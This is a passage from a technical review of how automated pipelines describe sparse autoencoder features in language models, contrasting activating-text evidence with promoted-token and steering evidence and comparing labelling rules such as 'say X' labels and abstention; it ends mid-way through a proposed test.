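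These gains contrast with the tie in the SPAR study, though the comparison is rough because the models and baselines differ. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent in *SAGE* practises almost exactly the task on which it is scored, by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. This makes its descriptions more precise. For one Gemma-2 2B feature, it found that code for locking shared data activates the feature but "He turned the lock on the door" does not.

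Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, offer an optional steering test, but by default it does not affect which description is chosen. Their agent ranks its hypotheses by seven measures, all about inputs. They report that a refined hypothesis beat the original one-shot description for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

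Those percentages are weak evidence that refinement helps. After four rounds, the agent has four refined candidates and one original, so if all five were equally good, a refined one would come first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. Individual cases are better evidence. For one feature, the original description mentioned knowledge and understanding in technology, and the refined ones correctly added that the text is informal French.

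*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents miss when they cannot steer. It reversed the task by giving the agent a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asking it to find the best matching feature among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2 9B. The agent can measure activations on any texts it writes, but only the researchers steer with the feature, after the agent has chosen it. Across 20 concepts, the best of ten agents scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.9 scored by features that experts chose. For steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

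The gap on steering is partly due to some of the experts' features coming from public steering presets, which means people had already selected them for their effect on output. Still, the agents' features were nearly as selective and much less effective, which suggests that doing well on activation tests is a poor guide to how a feature affects output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a formal argument and experiments on four model-SAE pairs. It also points to a check that takes less compute than steering. One backward pass per prompt, the computation normally used in training, estimates the effect of a small change to a feature, but measuring the effect of a large change still requires running the model with that change.

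Tools for gathering output evidence are more common in agents built for other tasks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can use the logit lens and activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity with values from another run, but this agent studies circuit components rather than labeling SAE features. An agent could also write its own experiments. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* recommends a general-purpose code notebook, which would allow any kind of steering test. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered a notebook but chose fixed tools because they are cheaper and easier to debug.

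### Showing steered text to the explainer

An explainer can read steered text without being an agent. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) generated the text in advance and gave all of it to a language model. They studied SAE features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of Gemma-3 4B to learn how a chat model represents its usual assistant persona, the characters it plays, and the characters in stories it writes.

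For each feature, the procedure is as follows:

1. The researchers run 12 prompts, four about the assistant's identity, four that assign a role and four that ask for a story.
2. They steer each prompt in both directions, at twice the feature's peak activation, and generate three texts per direction. This gives 72 steered texts.
3. They add 36 texts that the model wrote for the same prompts without steering.
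4. Qwen-3.7 Max reads all 108 texts, describes the most coherent change in behaviour, and marks which texts show it.
5. The researchers keep the feature only if at least 10 of the 12 texts show the effect in at least two of the six combinations of prompt type and direction. They then read the description and assign the final label by hand.

The unsteered texts are valuable because without them an explainer could mistake the model's ordinary style for an effect of the feature. Asking for the specific texts that show the effect also makes the description easier to check.

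Some of the effects would be very hard to infer from a list of promoted tokens. When the researchers amplified one layer-9 feature, the model stopped playing its assigned character and described what it would feel like to portray that character. Another feature made the model replace its answer with a list of further options.

The method has a narrower purpose than general labelling. The explainer reads no activating texts, so it describes only how a feature affects the output, and the researchers use separate activation statistics to work out where each feature is active. They also discard features without a clear and consistent effect. They left out layer 29 of 34 because steering there had little effect on the text in early trials. For features that close to the output, the tokens they promote may be more useful than sentences generated under steering.

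No published pipeline appears to give one explainer both activating texts and steered text for every feature, then compare its descriptions with ones based on activating texts and promoted tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could use all three kinds of evidence, but it seldom requested steered text.

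## How often do the two views disagree, and why?

Only one study appears to have sorted pairs of descriptions by how they relate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41 features, different but connected for 46, and unrelated for 13. These figures cover only features whose descriptions had already passed the researchers' tests, so they don't show how often the views disagree across all features. Other measurements suggest that how often they disagree depends heavily on the layer, and that some disagreements come from faulty evidence about a feature that has only one role.

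### Four relations between descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 50 MLP features and 50 residual-stream features from the 16,000-feature SAEs for Gemma-2 2B. They left out TokenChange because its descriptions often resembled VocabProj's.

| Relation | Share | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | The promoted tokens closely match the tokens in the activating texts | Feature 4878, layer 3, MLP. Both descriptions are about genres of storytelling |
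| Composition | 23% | The descriptions cover different aspects of the feature and together give a fuller account | Feature 5635, layer 19, MLP. MaxAct describes political events and milestones, VocabProj units of time |
| Abstraction | 23% | The promoted tokens represent a broader concept than the activating texts do | Feature 10714, layer 21, residual stream. VocabProj describes birdwatching and ornithology in general |
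| Different | 13% | The descriptions have no clear relation | Feature 1450, layer 19, MLP. MaxAct describes notable places, organisations and events, VocabProj self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

The two views disagree for 59% of these features if abstraction counts as disagreement, and for 36% if it doesn't. A broader VocabProj description may only mean that the explainer read five similar sentences and described them too narrowly. The sample is also small, with 13 unrelated pairs in 100, so the true share of unrelated pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The researchers do not report separate shares for the two kinds of feature, or how often two people would choose the same relation.

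The selection of features is a bigger problem. The researchers considered only descriptions that passed both the input-based and the output-based test. If both descriptions of a feature had to pass both tests, at most about 21% of Gemma's MLP features could be included, because VocabProj descriptions passed the input test for only that share. For residual-stream features the limit would be about half, because only 49% of MaxAct descriptions passed the output test.

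This filter could bias the shares in either direction. A VocabProj description that correctly names an effect may not indicate the trigger and so fail the input test, which would exclude some of the clearest disagreements. But the filter also excludes descriptions of meaningless token lists, many of which would have counted as different.

The example of an unrelated pair may not show a real disagreement. MaxAct's description of feature 1450 is vague enough to fit a large share of news articles. VocabProj's description mentions literature and philosophy, while TokenChange's is mainly about the word "general". The two output methods may well have found the same word, which the explainer then turned into a philosophical theme in one description. If so, the pair shows how an explainer can embellish a list, but is weak evidence about the feature. Reading the original sentences and tokens would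 settle this more reliably than comparing the descriptions.

### When a feature detects one thing and promotes another

Feature 5635, which links events to units of time, is a more convincing case of real disagreement. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* lists "Inauguration", "funeral", "Race" and "opening" among the words that activate it most. The feature promotes tokens such as "weekend" and "day", which form familiar phrases with some of these words, like "race weekend" and "opening day".

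Both descriptions can therefore be correct, although MaxAct's is too narrow because a race or a funeral need not be political. TokenChange's description is mainly about weeks and weekends, which supports the output-based description. Removing the feature from a sentence that ends in "the opening" would further test this by showing whether "weekend" becomes less likely.

Such disagreements should be common in late layers. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so its last few layers have to turn information about the input into a prediction. A feature that helps with this will often be active on one word and promote another.

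Some features have a simple effect but a complicated trigger. For example, the reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues found in layer 32 of Gemma-2 9B is active where words about reputation are likely to come next. An explainer would have to work out everything the model uses to predict such a word to describe the feature's inputs fully, but only has to notice that the promoted words are about reputation to describe its output. A MaxAct description of this feature may well be vague or incomplete even if the explainer reads the texts carefully. The same difficulty could explain why seven of the 50 descriptions in the SPAR audit missed what seemed to be an output feature.

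### How token overlap changes with depth

Arad and colleagues measured the relationship between inputs and outputs for 2,600 features of Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 of Gemma-2 9B, all from residual-stream SAEs. They gave each feature two scores, both based on $\ell$, the 20 tokens with the highest VocabProj scores.

For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and found the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the fraction that also appears in $\ell$:

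$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they ran the model on the prompt "In my experience," with and without strong amplification of the feature. In each run they found the token from $\ell$ that the model ranked highest, and combined its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

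The vocabulary size $|V|$ is about 256,000 tokens for Gemma-2, so the bracket is almost exactly 1 for any token with a reasonable chance of being generated. In practice, the output score is close to the increase in probability of the best token on the list.

The name "input score" is a little misleading, because the score measures agreement between the two views. It is high when the tokens that activate a feature are also at the top of its VocabProj list, whether or not the feature makes the model output them.

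In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The reverse tended to be true in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both. The two lists therefore agree most often in the layers where the listed tokens have the least effect on the output. Someone comparing MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions would find them similar for many early features, even though the VocabProj description is wrong about what those features do.

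One layer-11 feature of Gemma-2 2B, whose top tokens are all forms of "engineer" and "engineering", has an input score of 0.76 and an output score of 0. A layer-22 feature whose top tokens are forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified the layer-22 feature moderately, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The two views can be about related subjects even when the input score is zero. For example, a feature that is active on "blonde" and promotes "hair" would get zero, though most people would call its two descriptions related. Counting identical tokens therefore overstates how often the views disagree in late layers.

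The output scores also give reason for caution about VocabProj in general. About 60% of the features scored below 0.01, which means that strong amplification raised none of the 20 listed tokens by much more than one percentage point. This result comes from one prompt and one steering strength, so some of these features may have an effect under other conditions. Still, the score seems to measure something useful. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, rose from 0.29 to 0.55 on layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 on layer 31.

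### Lists that mix the trigger and the effect

The few features with high scores on both measures are especially easy to misread. One layer-18 feature of Gemma-2 2B has a VocabProj list made up almost entirely of "contact" in various spellings and languages. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote "lenses" over and over. Another feature's list begins with forms of "long", and amplifying that feature made the model write "term". A third feature's list begins with forms of "mission" and also includes "statement", "Impossible" and "Viejo" (as in Mission Viejo, a city in California). Amplifying it made the model write "statement".

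In each case, the trigger appears at the top of the list, and the tokens that the feature promotes are further down. Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than by chance. For features with high input scores, the words the model wrote under steering tended to be associated with the top VocabProj token. The sample was fairly small, at 100 to 200 word pairs per model.

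This is a problem for pipelines that show the explainer only a few promoted tokens. "Lenses" is 18th on the "contact" list, and "term" is 16th on the "long" list. Neuronpedia and ByteDance both show ten promoted tokens, so their explainers would get no sign of either effect, and the two kinds of evidence would seem to agree on "contact" or "long". Removing spelling variants before choosing the top ten would be a simple way to keep more useful tokens.

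### Why early layers differ between models

Gemma-2, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. An early feature that detects "engineer" can therefore give "engineer" a high VocabProj score whether or not it leads the model to write the word.

Llama-3.1 8B has separate matrices for the two jobs, which makes it a useful comparison. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, produced two token lists for each feature from the weights alone:

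$$\ell_E = W_E\, e_i \qquad \ell_U = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, $d_i$ its decoder direction, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The list on the left shows which input tokens should activate the feature, and the one on the right is ordinary VocabProj. Liu and Deng called a list semantic if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

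In Llama, almost none of the VocabProj lists from the first layers passed, but more than half of those from the last layer did. Many of the encoder lists passed in the early layers, and almost none did after the first third of the model. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% of either kind passed. In Gemma-2, the VocabProj lists passed often in early layers, less often in the middle and more often again towards the end. The encoder lists followed a similar curve, as expected, because the model has a shared matrix and the SAEs' encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned.

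Together with the results of Arad and colleagues, this suggests that VocabProj fails in different ways in the early layers of these two models. In Gemma-2, it often gives a clear list that just repeats the trigger, so the two views seem to agree when they shouldn't. In Llama, it more often gives a list with no clear theme, so the views seem to disagree. VocabProj's scores on the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues only partly fit this account. It scored 50% on Gemma's residual-stream features and 18% on Llama's, but it scored only 24% on GPT-2's, even though GPT-2 shares one matrix like Gemma-2.

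The pass rates are less informative than their pattern across layers. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median value for a chosen layer, so a different choice would give different rates. They also required similar spelling, which favours lists like "trust", "Trust" and "distrust" over lists like "week", "day" and "year", which might fail although a person would see the theme at once. The averages of 24% for Gemma-2 2B and 26% for Gemma-2 9B therefore don't measure how many features have an output people can understand.

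Liu and Deng also checked whether the VocabProj lists predict real effects. They took 100 semantic features per layer from Gemma-2 9B and Llama, ran the model on the text that most activates each feature, and set that feature's activation to zero. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without a clear list did. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the layers tested, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

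This result does not necessarily conflict with the near-zero output scores that Arad and colleagues found in early layers, because the two tests measure different things. A logit can change by a whole point while the token remains very unlikely. Liu and Deng also report the size of each change without its direction, so their figures do not show whether the features promoted their top tokens. Together, the results suggest that a clear VocabProj list often identifies tokens whose scores the feature affects, but not necessarily words the model will write.

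### Are features with clear inputs harder to describe by their outputs?

Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, so features that scored higher on one tended to score slightly lower on the other. They compared features at a fixed steering strength because any feature can produce an obvious effect if amplified enough.

Intervention scores were higher for real features with their own descriptions than for features given the wrong descriptions or features from an SAE with random weights, so the scores do reflect information about the features' effects.

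The correlation does not measure how often the two descriptions disagree. Feature 5635 has a fairly clear trigger and a clear effect, so it could score well on both tests even though its two descriptions differ. A feature that detects and promotes the same hard-to-describe pattern could score badly on both, even though its input and output match completely. The result shows that a feature with a poor input description can still have a good output description. It comes from one late layer, where features with simple outputs are common.

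### Effects that pass through later layers

A VocabProj description can also be wrong because it leaves out what later layers do with the feature. For example, the layer-8 "primary" feature made the model repeat "school".

Comparing VocabProj with TokenChange helps check the output evidence. If both give the same clear list, that evidence is probably sound, and any difference from the activating texts is more likely to be real. If TokenChange gives a clear but different list, the later layers have probably changed the feature's effect. For the "primary" feature, TokenChange should show "school" rising more than "primary" does.

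If neither list has a theme, the feature may have no effect that single tokens can express, or the clamp may be too strong. Repeating the test at a few lower clamp values would help rule out the second explanation. Researchers could also remove the feature from texts that activate it naturally, as Liu and Deng did, and see which tokens become less likely. Removal keeps the model closer to its normal state than amplification does, and it tests the feature in the contexts where it normally activates, which a single neutral prompt may not resemble.

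### Unrepresentative texts and several meanings

Sometimes the output evidence is correct and the description of the inputs is wrong. When Paulo and colleagues showed an explainer only the strongest examples for one feature, it wrote that the feature represents buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When they showed it examples from across the whole range of activations, it wrote a broader description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader description was much better at predicting where the feature is active, scoring 93% on detection against 74% for the narrower one. Suppose this feature also promoted words about television. Those words would seem unrelated to buffers, but would make sense to an explainer that had seen the weaker examples.

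Showing the explainer random activating texts as well as the top ones would expose this problem, but random texts do not always produce a better description. For another feature, the top examples led to a description about food and leftovers that scored 89% on detection. The description from the wider range of examples mentioned prepositions, articles and words for quantity, and scored 54%. A pipeline should therefore write both descriptions and test them on new texts from every part of the activation range. If the higher-scoring description fits the promoted tokens, the choice of examples probably caused the original disagreement.

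The "buffer" feature may also have several meanings that share a few letters. An SAE feature writes the same output direction whenever it is active, so VocabProj gives one token list for all the meanings. That list may fit only one meaning, or none very well. Researchers could group the activating texts by meaning, remove the feature from each group, and compare which tokens become less likely. If the tokens differ between groups, the feature's effect depends on context. A single MaxAct description and a single VocabProj description could then both be partly right and still seem unrelated.

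### Roles that no token expresses

Some features may have a clear role that a list of tokens cannot describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that represent a position in the text. Such a feature might be active on the tenth token of every passage, whatever that token is. VocabProj would still return its 50 highest-scoring tokens, and an explainer might find a theme in them by chance. Researchers could test whether a feature responds only to position by shuffling the words in some of the texts that activate it. If it does, it should be active in the same places as before.

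Other features may affect which positions the model draws information from. In an attention layer, each position produces a query, which helps determine which positions it attends to, and a key, which helps determine how strongly other positions attend to it. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's output direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer to predict its effect on attention. At every depth in all three models, they found features predicted to focus a position's attention on very few others and features predicted to attract unusually strong attention.

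They then removed these features one at a time, testing up to 100 in each set, and measured how attention changed. For features that focus attention, the median effect was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a comparable feature. For features that attract attention, it was 9 to 37 times as large. Ratios this high can occur when the comparison features have almost no effect, so they are stronger evidence that the predicted effect exists than that it is large. Still, neither VocabProj nor a set of activating texts would reveal these roles directly.

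Features of this kind may help explain why Arad and colleagues found low scores on both measures in the middle layers. Liu and Deng found that predicted effects on attention in the Gemma-2 models were strongest in the middle layers and tended to be larger for features without a clear token list. The two studies did not test the same features, so this is only a plausible connection. A low output score could also mean that VocabProj selected the wrong 20 tokens for a feature that does affect the model's words. Running TokenChange and the attention test on the same middle-layer features would help separate these explanations.

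## How should a single label deal with a disagreement?

When the activating texts and the promoted tokens suggest different interpretations, a pipeline must still decide what to store. It can include both interpretations in one label, choose one, mark the label as a claim about output, give several labels, or give none. Nobody appears to have compared these rules on the same evidence, so the support for each comes mostly from examples. The examples support storing both interpretations and claiming a connection between them only after testing it. A short label for a diagram or search page can then use whichever interpretation its readers need.

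### Stating both sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues have the explainer describe both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. The explainer may connect the two if they are related, and otherwise should "simply state the input and output". This rule works best when neither description makes sense alone, as with feature 5635 of Gemma-2 2B, which is active on words like "funeral" and promotes words like "day".

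The drawback is that the explainer has to decide whether the two sides are related and cannot check the answer. Language models are good at inventing connections between topics. The prompt also gives little guidance, because its one worked example places a trigger and an effect side by side without explaining how they are connected. It therefore doesn't include a good link or a case where the explainer should refuse to make one.

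Merging two conflicting descriptions into one statement seems to be a mistake. The merged summaries that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried did worse than their other ensembles, and summarising is especially risky when the descriptions disagree. For feature 5635, a natural summary of the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions would be "the scheduling of political events", which sounds more precise than either description but is wrong about the feature.

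### Choosing one side

Zhuo and colleagues tell the explainer to combine the two kinds of evidence when they agree and to use the clearer one when they diverge, rather than force both into a single explanation. This rule is sensible when one kind is noise, as when a feature has a clear trigger but its promoted tokens share no theme. Using both would then probably make the label worse.

But when both kinds of evidence are clear, the rule discards a correct half of the description. Clarity is also a poor guide to whether the evidence is right. In the early layers of Gemma-2, VocabProj often gives a very tidy list that only repeats the trigger. An explainer could easily mistake it for strong evidence about output.

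Users cannot tell from the confidence ratings what the explainer discarded. In the ByteDance prompt, "High" means that the activating texts and the promoted tokens are both coherent and specific, and "Medium" means that only one of them is clear. Feature 5635's texts and tokens are each clear but don't match, so an explainer could reasonably rate the label "time words" as high. Finding such features would require a separate flag for disagreement, which would add only a word to each answer.

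The same prompt uses layer depth as a tiebreaker, which favours an output label for an ambiguous feature in a late layer. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* provides some independent support for treating late features differently. When its author replaced the named entities in a prompt, about 80% to 92% of early-layer features were active for both versions, but only 0% to 50% of late-layer features were. Late features that promote a particular answer would behave this way, since a different entity usually requires a different answer.

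Depth is a poor guide to individual cases, though. The prompt gives no cut-offs, so layer 19 of a 26-layer model could count as middle or deep. Features 5635 and 1450 are both in that layer, and the two descriptions of 1450 seem unrelated. A rule based on depth alone would treat both features the same way.

The instructions are also inconsistent about what should override depth. Zhuo and colleagues allow either activating texts or promoted tokens to do so in their general instructions, but mention only promoted tokens in the part of the prompt they fill in for each feature. For an early layer, that part should mention activating texts instead, because VocabProj is least reliable there.

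### What a "say X" label claims

A "say X" label names the output that a feature promotes. Zhuo and colleagues require this wording, with "Say however" for promoted tokens and "Don't Say apology" for suppressed ones, and ban alternatives such as "produce" or "generate". The fixed form makes output labels easy to recognise and count. A "don't say" label requires the explainer to know which tokens the feature suppresses, which Neuronpedia's hybrid method doesn't show it.

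Short labels can be ambiguous without the prefix. Recent labels from Neuronpedia's hybrid method include "adjust", "gather" and "altogether", which don't tell a reader whether the feature is active on the word or promotes it. Two explainers using that method labeled the same layer-0 feature of Gemma-2 2B "con" and "science/tech". The feature's example text contains "non-consecutively" in a sentence about a study population, so "con" may describe a piece of that word and "science/tech" the topic.

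The convention is prominent in Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped the features by hand. In their diagram, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which in turn activate "say Austin" features. "Texas" features also contribute to the answer.

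They then tested these groups by clamping them to a negative multiple of their original activation. The model named other state capitals when they inhibited the "Dallas" group, and gave completions that weren't capitals when they inhibited the "say a capital" group. The researchers had chosen the labels before measuring these effects, so the results are good evidence that the labels were right for this prompt. They are weaker evidence about individual features, since each test changed a whole group.

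In these graphs, "say" seems to mean a push on the very next token, not any influence on what the model writes. In one example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote the second line, "rabbit" features were active on the line break. These helped determine the whole line, which ended in "rabbit". The label "say rabbit" went to other features, which were active just before that final word.

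A feature without the prefix can therefore be useful for steering. When Lindsey and colleagues added features for a planned word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

A feature's effect can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the "4 + 5" features pushed the model towards saying "9", but they also supplied the 9 it needed to compute 27. The label "say 9" would describe their default effect and leave out the one that mattered more here.

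Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, turned the convention into instructions for GPT-5 mini, which receives five activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. If the most active tokens are content words, the label should name the concept. If they are structural words, such as prepositions or punctuation just before a concept, the label should be "say X". The model also checks whether the same thing consistently follows the active token. If the evidence is unclear, it should drop "say", because "say X" is the stronger claim.

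The distinction between content and structural words fails for some output features, though the caution is reasonable. "Funeral" is a content word, so the explainer should label feature 5635 as "events". But if "day" or "weekend" often follows the active word, the other instruction calls for the label "say a time word". The explainer would then have to resolve a conflict between the instructions as well as one in the evidence.

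There is a larger problem with "say X" labels, which is that researchers assign them on very different grounds:

- Zhuo and colleagues rely on tokens from VocabProj.
- Patel and colleagues give most weight to the activating texts, including what follows the active token.
- The author of *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* uses a feature's responses to specially designed prompts.
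- Lindsey and colleagues label features by hand and then change them to test the result.

A useful standard for labels such as "say 8" comes from Hanna and Ameisen's work on whether models plan rhymes. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they require that a feature predict a token before the model writes it and causally affect that token. A pipeline could reserve "say 8" for features that meet both conditions, and use "before 8" for features that are merely active before the digit 8.

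### Giving no label or several

Zhuo and colleagues let the explainer answer "Uninterpretable" and tell it that "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention." This is good advice for a feature with vague activating texts and a meaningless token list, since a confident label could mislead anyone who used it. But readers may take "Uninterpretable" as a fact about the feature. A feature that mainly affects attention could have a clear role and still get this label, because neither kind of evidence would show that role. The label "No pattern in texts or tokens" would be longer but more accurate.

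Abstaining also scores poorly in most evaluations. A random guess passes the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues a third of the time, while a pipeline that gives no description would normally get no credit. A fair comparison would report both how many features each pipeline described and how often those descriptions passed.

A pipeline can also give a feature several descriptions. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues developed this approach in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* for features that respond to several unrelated things. PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then reads the 20 texts in each cluster that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they share.

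The researchers tested each description with ten new texts written to fit it and 1,000 random ones. Their main score is the chance that a text written from the description activates the feature more than a random text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared PRISM with the full raw ensemble of Gur-Arieh and colleagues on three kinds of feature:

| Kind of feature | Raw ensemble | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
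|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small, residual SAE | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, residual SAE | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best-of-five scores overstate how well PRISM would serve someone reading all five descriptions. Kopf and colleagues chose the best description by the same score they report, while the raw ensemble had only one attempt. Even with this advantage, PRISM was clearly ahead only on the neurons. That makes some sense, because SAEs are supposed to separate the unrelated meanings that neurons mix together.

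PRISM always writes five descriptions, even if a feature has only one meaning. For one Gemma feature, all five are about time. Kopf and colleagues use the similarity between the descriptions to estimate how many meanings a feature has, and in a small study their estimates agreed well with human ratings. Increasing the number of clusters made the best description better but the average description worse.

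All five of PRISM's descriptions are about activating texts, so it can handle a feature with several triggers, but not one whose trigger differs from its effect. The latter would get five descriptions of the same trigger. PRISM is most useful for a disagreement when the promoted tokens fit only one of the feature's meanings, because a single summary might have left that meaning out.

### Applying the rules to three features

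The labels below are illustrations, not the output of any pipeline. The "Top" feature is the one from GPT-2 small that promotes completions such as "ography" and " notch". The labels for feature 1450 use MaxAct's vague description of places and organisations, and the word "general" from TokenChange's description.

| Rule | "Top" feature | Feature 5635 | Feature 1450 | Keeps and loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
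| State both sides | On "Top", promotes completions such as "ography" | On events, promotes time words, as in "race weekend" | On notable places and organisations; promotes "general" | Keeps trigger and effect, loses brevity |
| Take the clearer side | "Top" | Time words | Perhaps "general" | Keeps one side, loses the other |
| Let depth break ties | Say "ography" | Say a time word, if layer 19 counts as deep | Say "general", if layer 19 counts as deep | Keeps the effect in late layers, loses the trigger |
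| Use "say X" | Say a completion of "Top" | Say a time word | Say "general" | Keeps the effect, usually loses the trigger |
| Abstain if unclear | Not needed | Not needed | Uninterpretable | Avoids a false label, loses partial evidence |
| Give several descriptions | Different uses of "Top" | Elections, funerals, races, openings | Places, organisations, events | Keeps several triggers, loses the effect |

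The "Top" feature shows that a "say X" label sometimes has to mention the trigger. "Say ography" names a token the feature promotes, but few readers would understand from it why the feature also promotes " notch". "Say a completion of 'Top'" explains both tokens, and an explainer could only write it after connecting the activating examples with the output effects.

For feature 5635, each half is correct but incomplete on its own. "Events" leaves out the feature's effect on the output, and "say a time word" suggests the feature could be active before any date or duration.

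Stating both sides works worst for feature 1450. The trigger in its two-part label is too vague to rule out much text, even though the label looks as informative as the one for feature 5635. Giving the two labels equal weight would be a mistake. "Uninterpretable" is safer for now, with a note that TokenChange points to "general" so that someone can check it later.

### Which label for which use?

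People who use features to find certain inputs need to know what activates each feature. Someone looking for a feature that detects funerals would miss feature 5635 if its only label were "say a time word". They would also want to know what else activates it, since each additional trigger could cause a false alarm. Several descriptions are worth the extra reading here, provided that somebody has tested each one on new texts.

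For steering, the effect matters more than the trigger. A "say X" label is a good starting point if it comes from an experiment that changed the feature, and less so if it comes from VocabProj alone. The trigger is still worth storing, because an effect may appear only in some contexts. If the output evidence has no clear theme, abstaining is better than using the trigger as the label, because a label such as "events" would suggest that amplifying the feature makes the model write about events.

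Short "say X" labels work best for circuits. The arrows in an attribution graph already show which features activate which others, so the label doesn't have to name the trigger. But it must distinguish a feature that represents a concept from one that makes the model more likely to say it. If "capital" and "say a capital" shared a label, the graph would hide one of the steps that leads to "Austin". Patel and colleagues therefore tell GPT-5 mini never to group these two kinds of feature together, and to keep features that suppress a concept separate from both.

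They tested their pipeline on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline found a group of features for that step in 97 of them. Setting those features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. Short labels were evidently good enough for this purpose, but on arithmetic prompts they were too coarse to capture the structure that other researchers had found.

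A pipeline that serves all three uses should store a two-part description, "on A, promotes B", because a short label can be derived from it later, whereas nobody could recover "funeral" from the label "say a time word". Patel and colleagues use a practical compromise in which each description begins with a label of one to five words, followed by a fragment or two of detail, for a total of 10 to 35 words. A diagram can show only the label at first, then the rest when a reader selects the feature.

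The ByteDance format is less flexible. Zhuo and colleagues ban phrases such as "activates on nouns", which helps keep labels short but rules out the most natural wording for a trigger.

Mentioning B can mislead a scorer that has to identify activating texts. The simplest solution is to score the label's two halves separately, using A for the input test and B for the output test.

### Has anyone compared the rules?

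A few published comparisons come close to testing which rule is better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues let the explainer connect the two sides in their raw ensemble, while their concatenated ensemble only lists them. Their scores can't isolate the effect of the rule, because the two ensembles also differ in length and in the number of explainer calls. PRISM and the raw ensemble differ even more, because they use different texts and prompts.

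Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with groups that people had made for 15 attribution graphs. A language model read a description of each group and tried to pick its one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups, which used the 50 most influential features in each graph, and 67% of the time for the human ones. When it had to pick out activating texts instead, both scores were about 82%. These results support the pipeline as a whole, but they don't show whether the "say X" instructions helped.

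A direct comparison of the rules would use only features whose activating examples and output effects disagree. It would change only the instruction about conflicts and keep the explainer and the evidence the same. Averages over all features could easily hide a difference, since the rules give much the same label when the examples and effects agree.

### Testing the link in a two-part label

Good scores for both halves of a label do not show that the connection between them is real. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money, and promotes "account". An explainer labels it "on rivers, promotes banking words". The first half passes the input test because texts about rivers activate the feature, and the second half passes the output test because amplifying the feature makes the model write about accounts. But the feature may have no noticeable effect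 on banking words in texts about rivers, where "account" was unlikely to begin with.

The output test cannot detect this mistake because it uses neutral prompts. A researcher forces the feature to be active on those prompts, so the test does not measure what the feature does in the contexts that normally activate it.

A better test would change the feature in both places. No published study appears to have done this for automatic two-part labels, so the following is a proposal:

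1. Take A and B from the label, and choose a fixed list of tokens for B before running the model.
2. Collect new texts that fit A and activate the feature. Remove the feature from each one and measure how much less likely the B tokens become.
3. Collect similar texts that do not activate the feature. Add it at a strength typical of the first set, and measure how much more likely the B tokens become.
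4. Repeat both measurements with other features from the same layer, and with unrelated tokens that are about as common as B.

If $P_B(x, a)$ is the total probability of the B tokens after text $x$ when the feature's activation is $a$, the log-odds are

$$L_B(x, a) = \log \frac{P_B(x, a)}{1 - P_B(x, a)}$$

and the two average effects are

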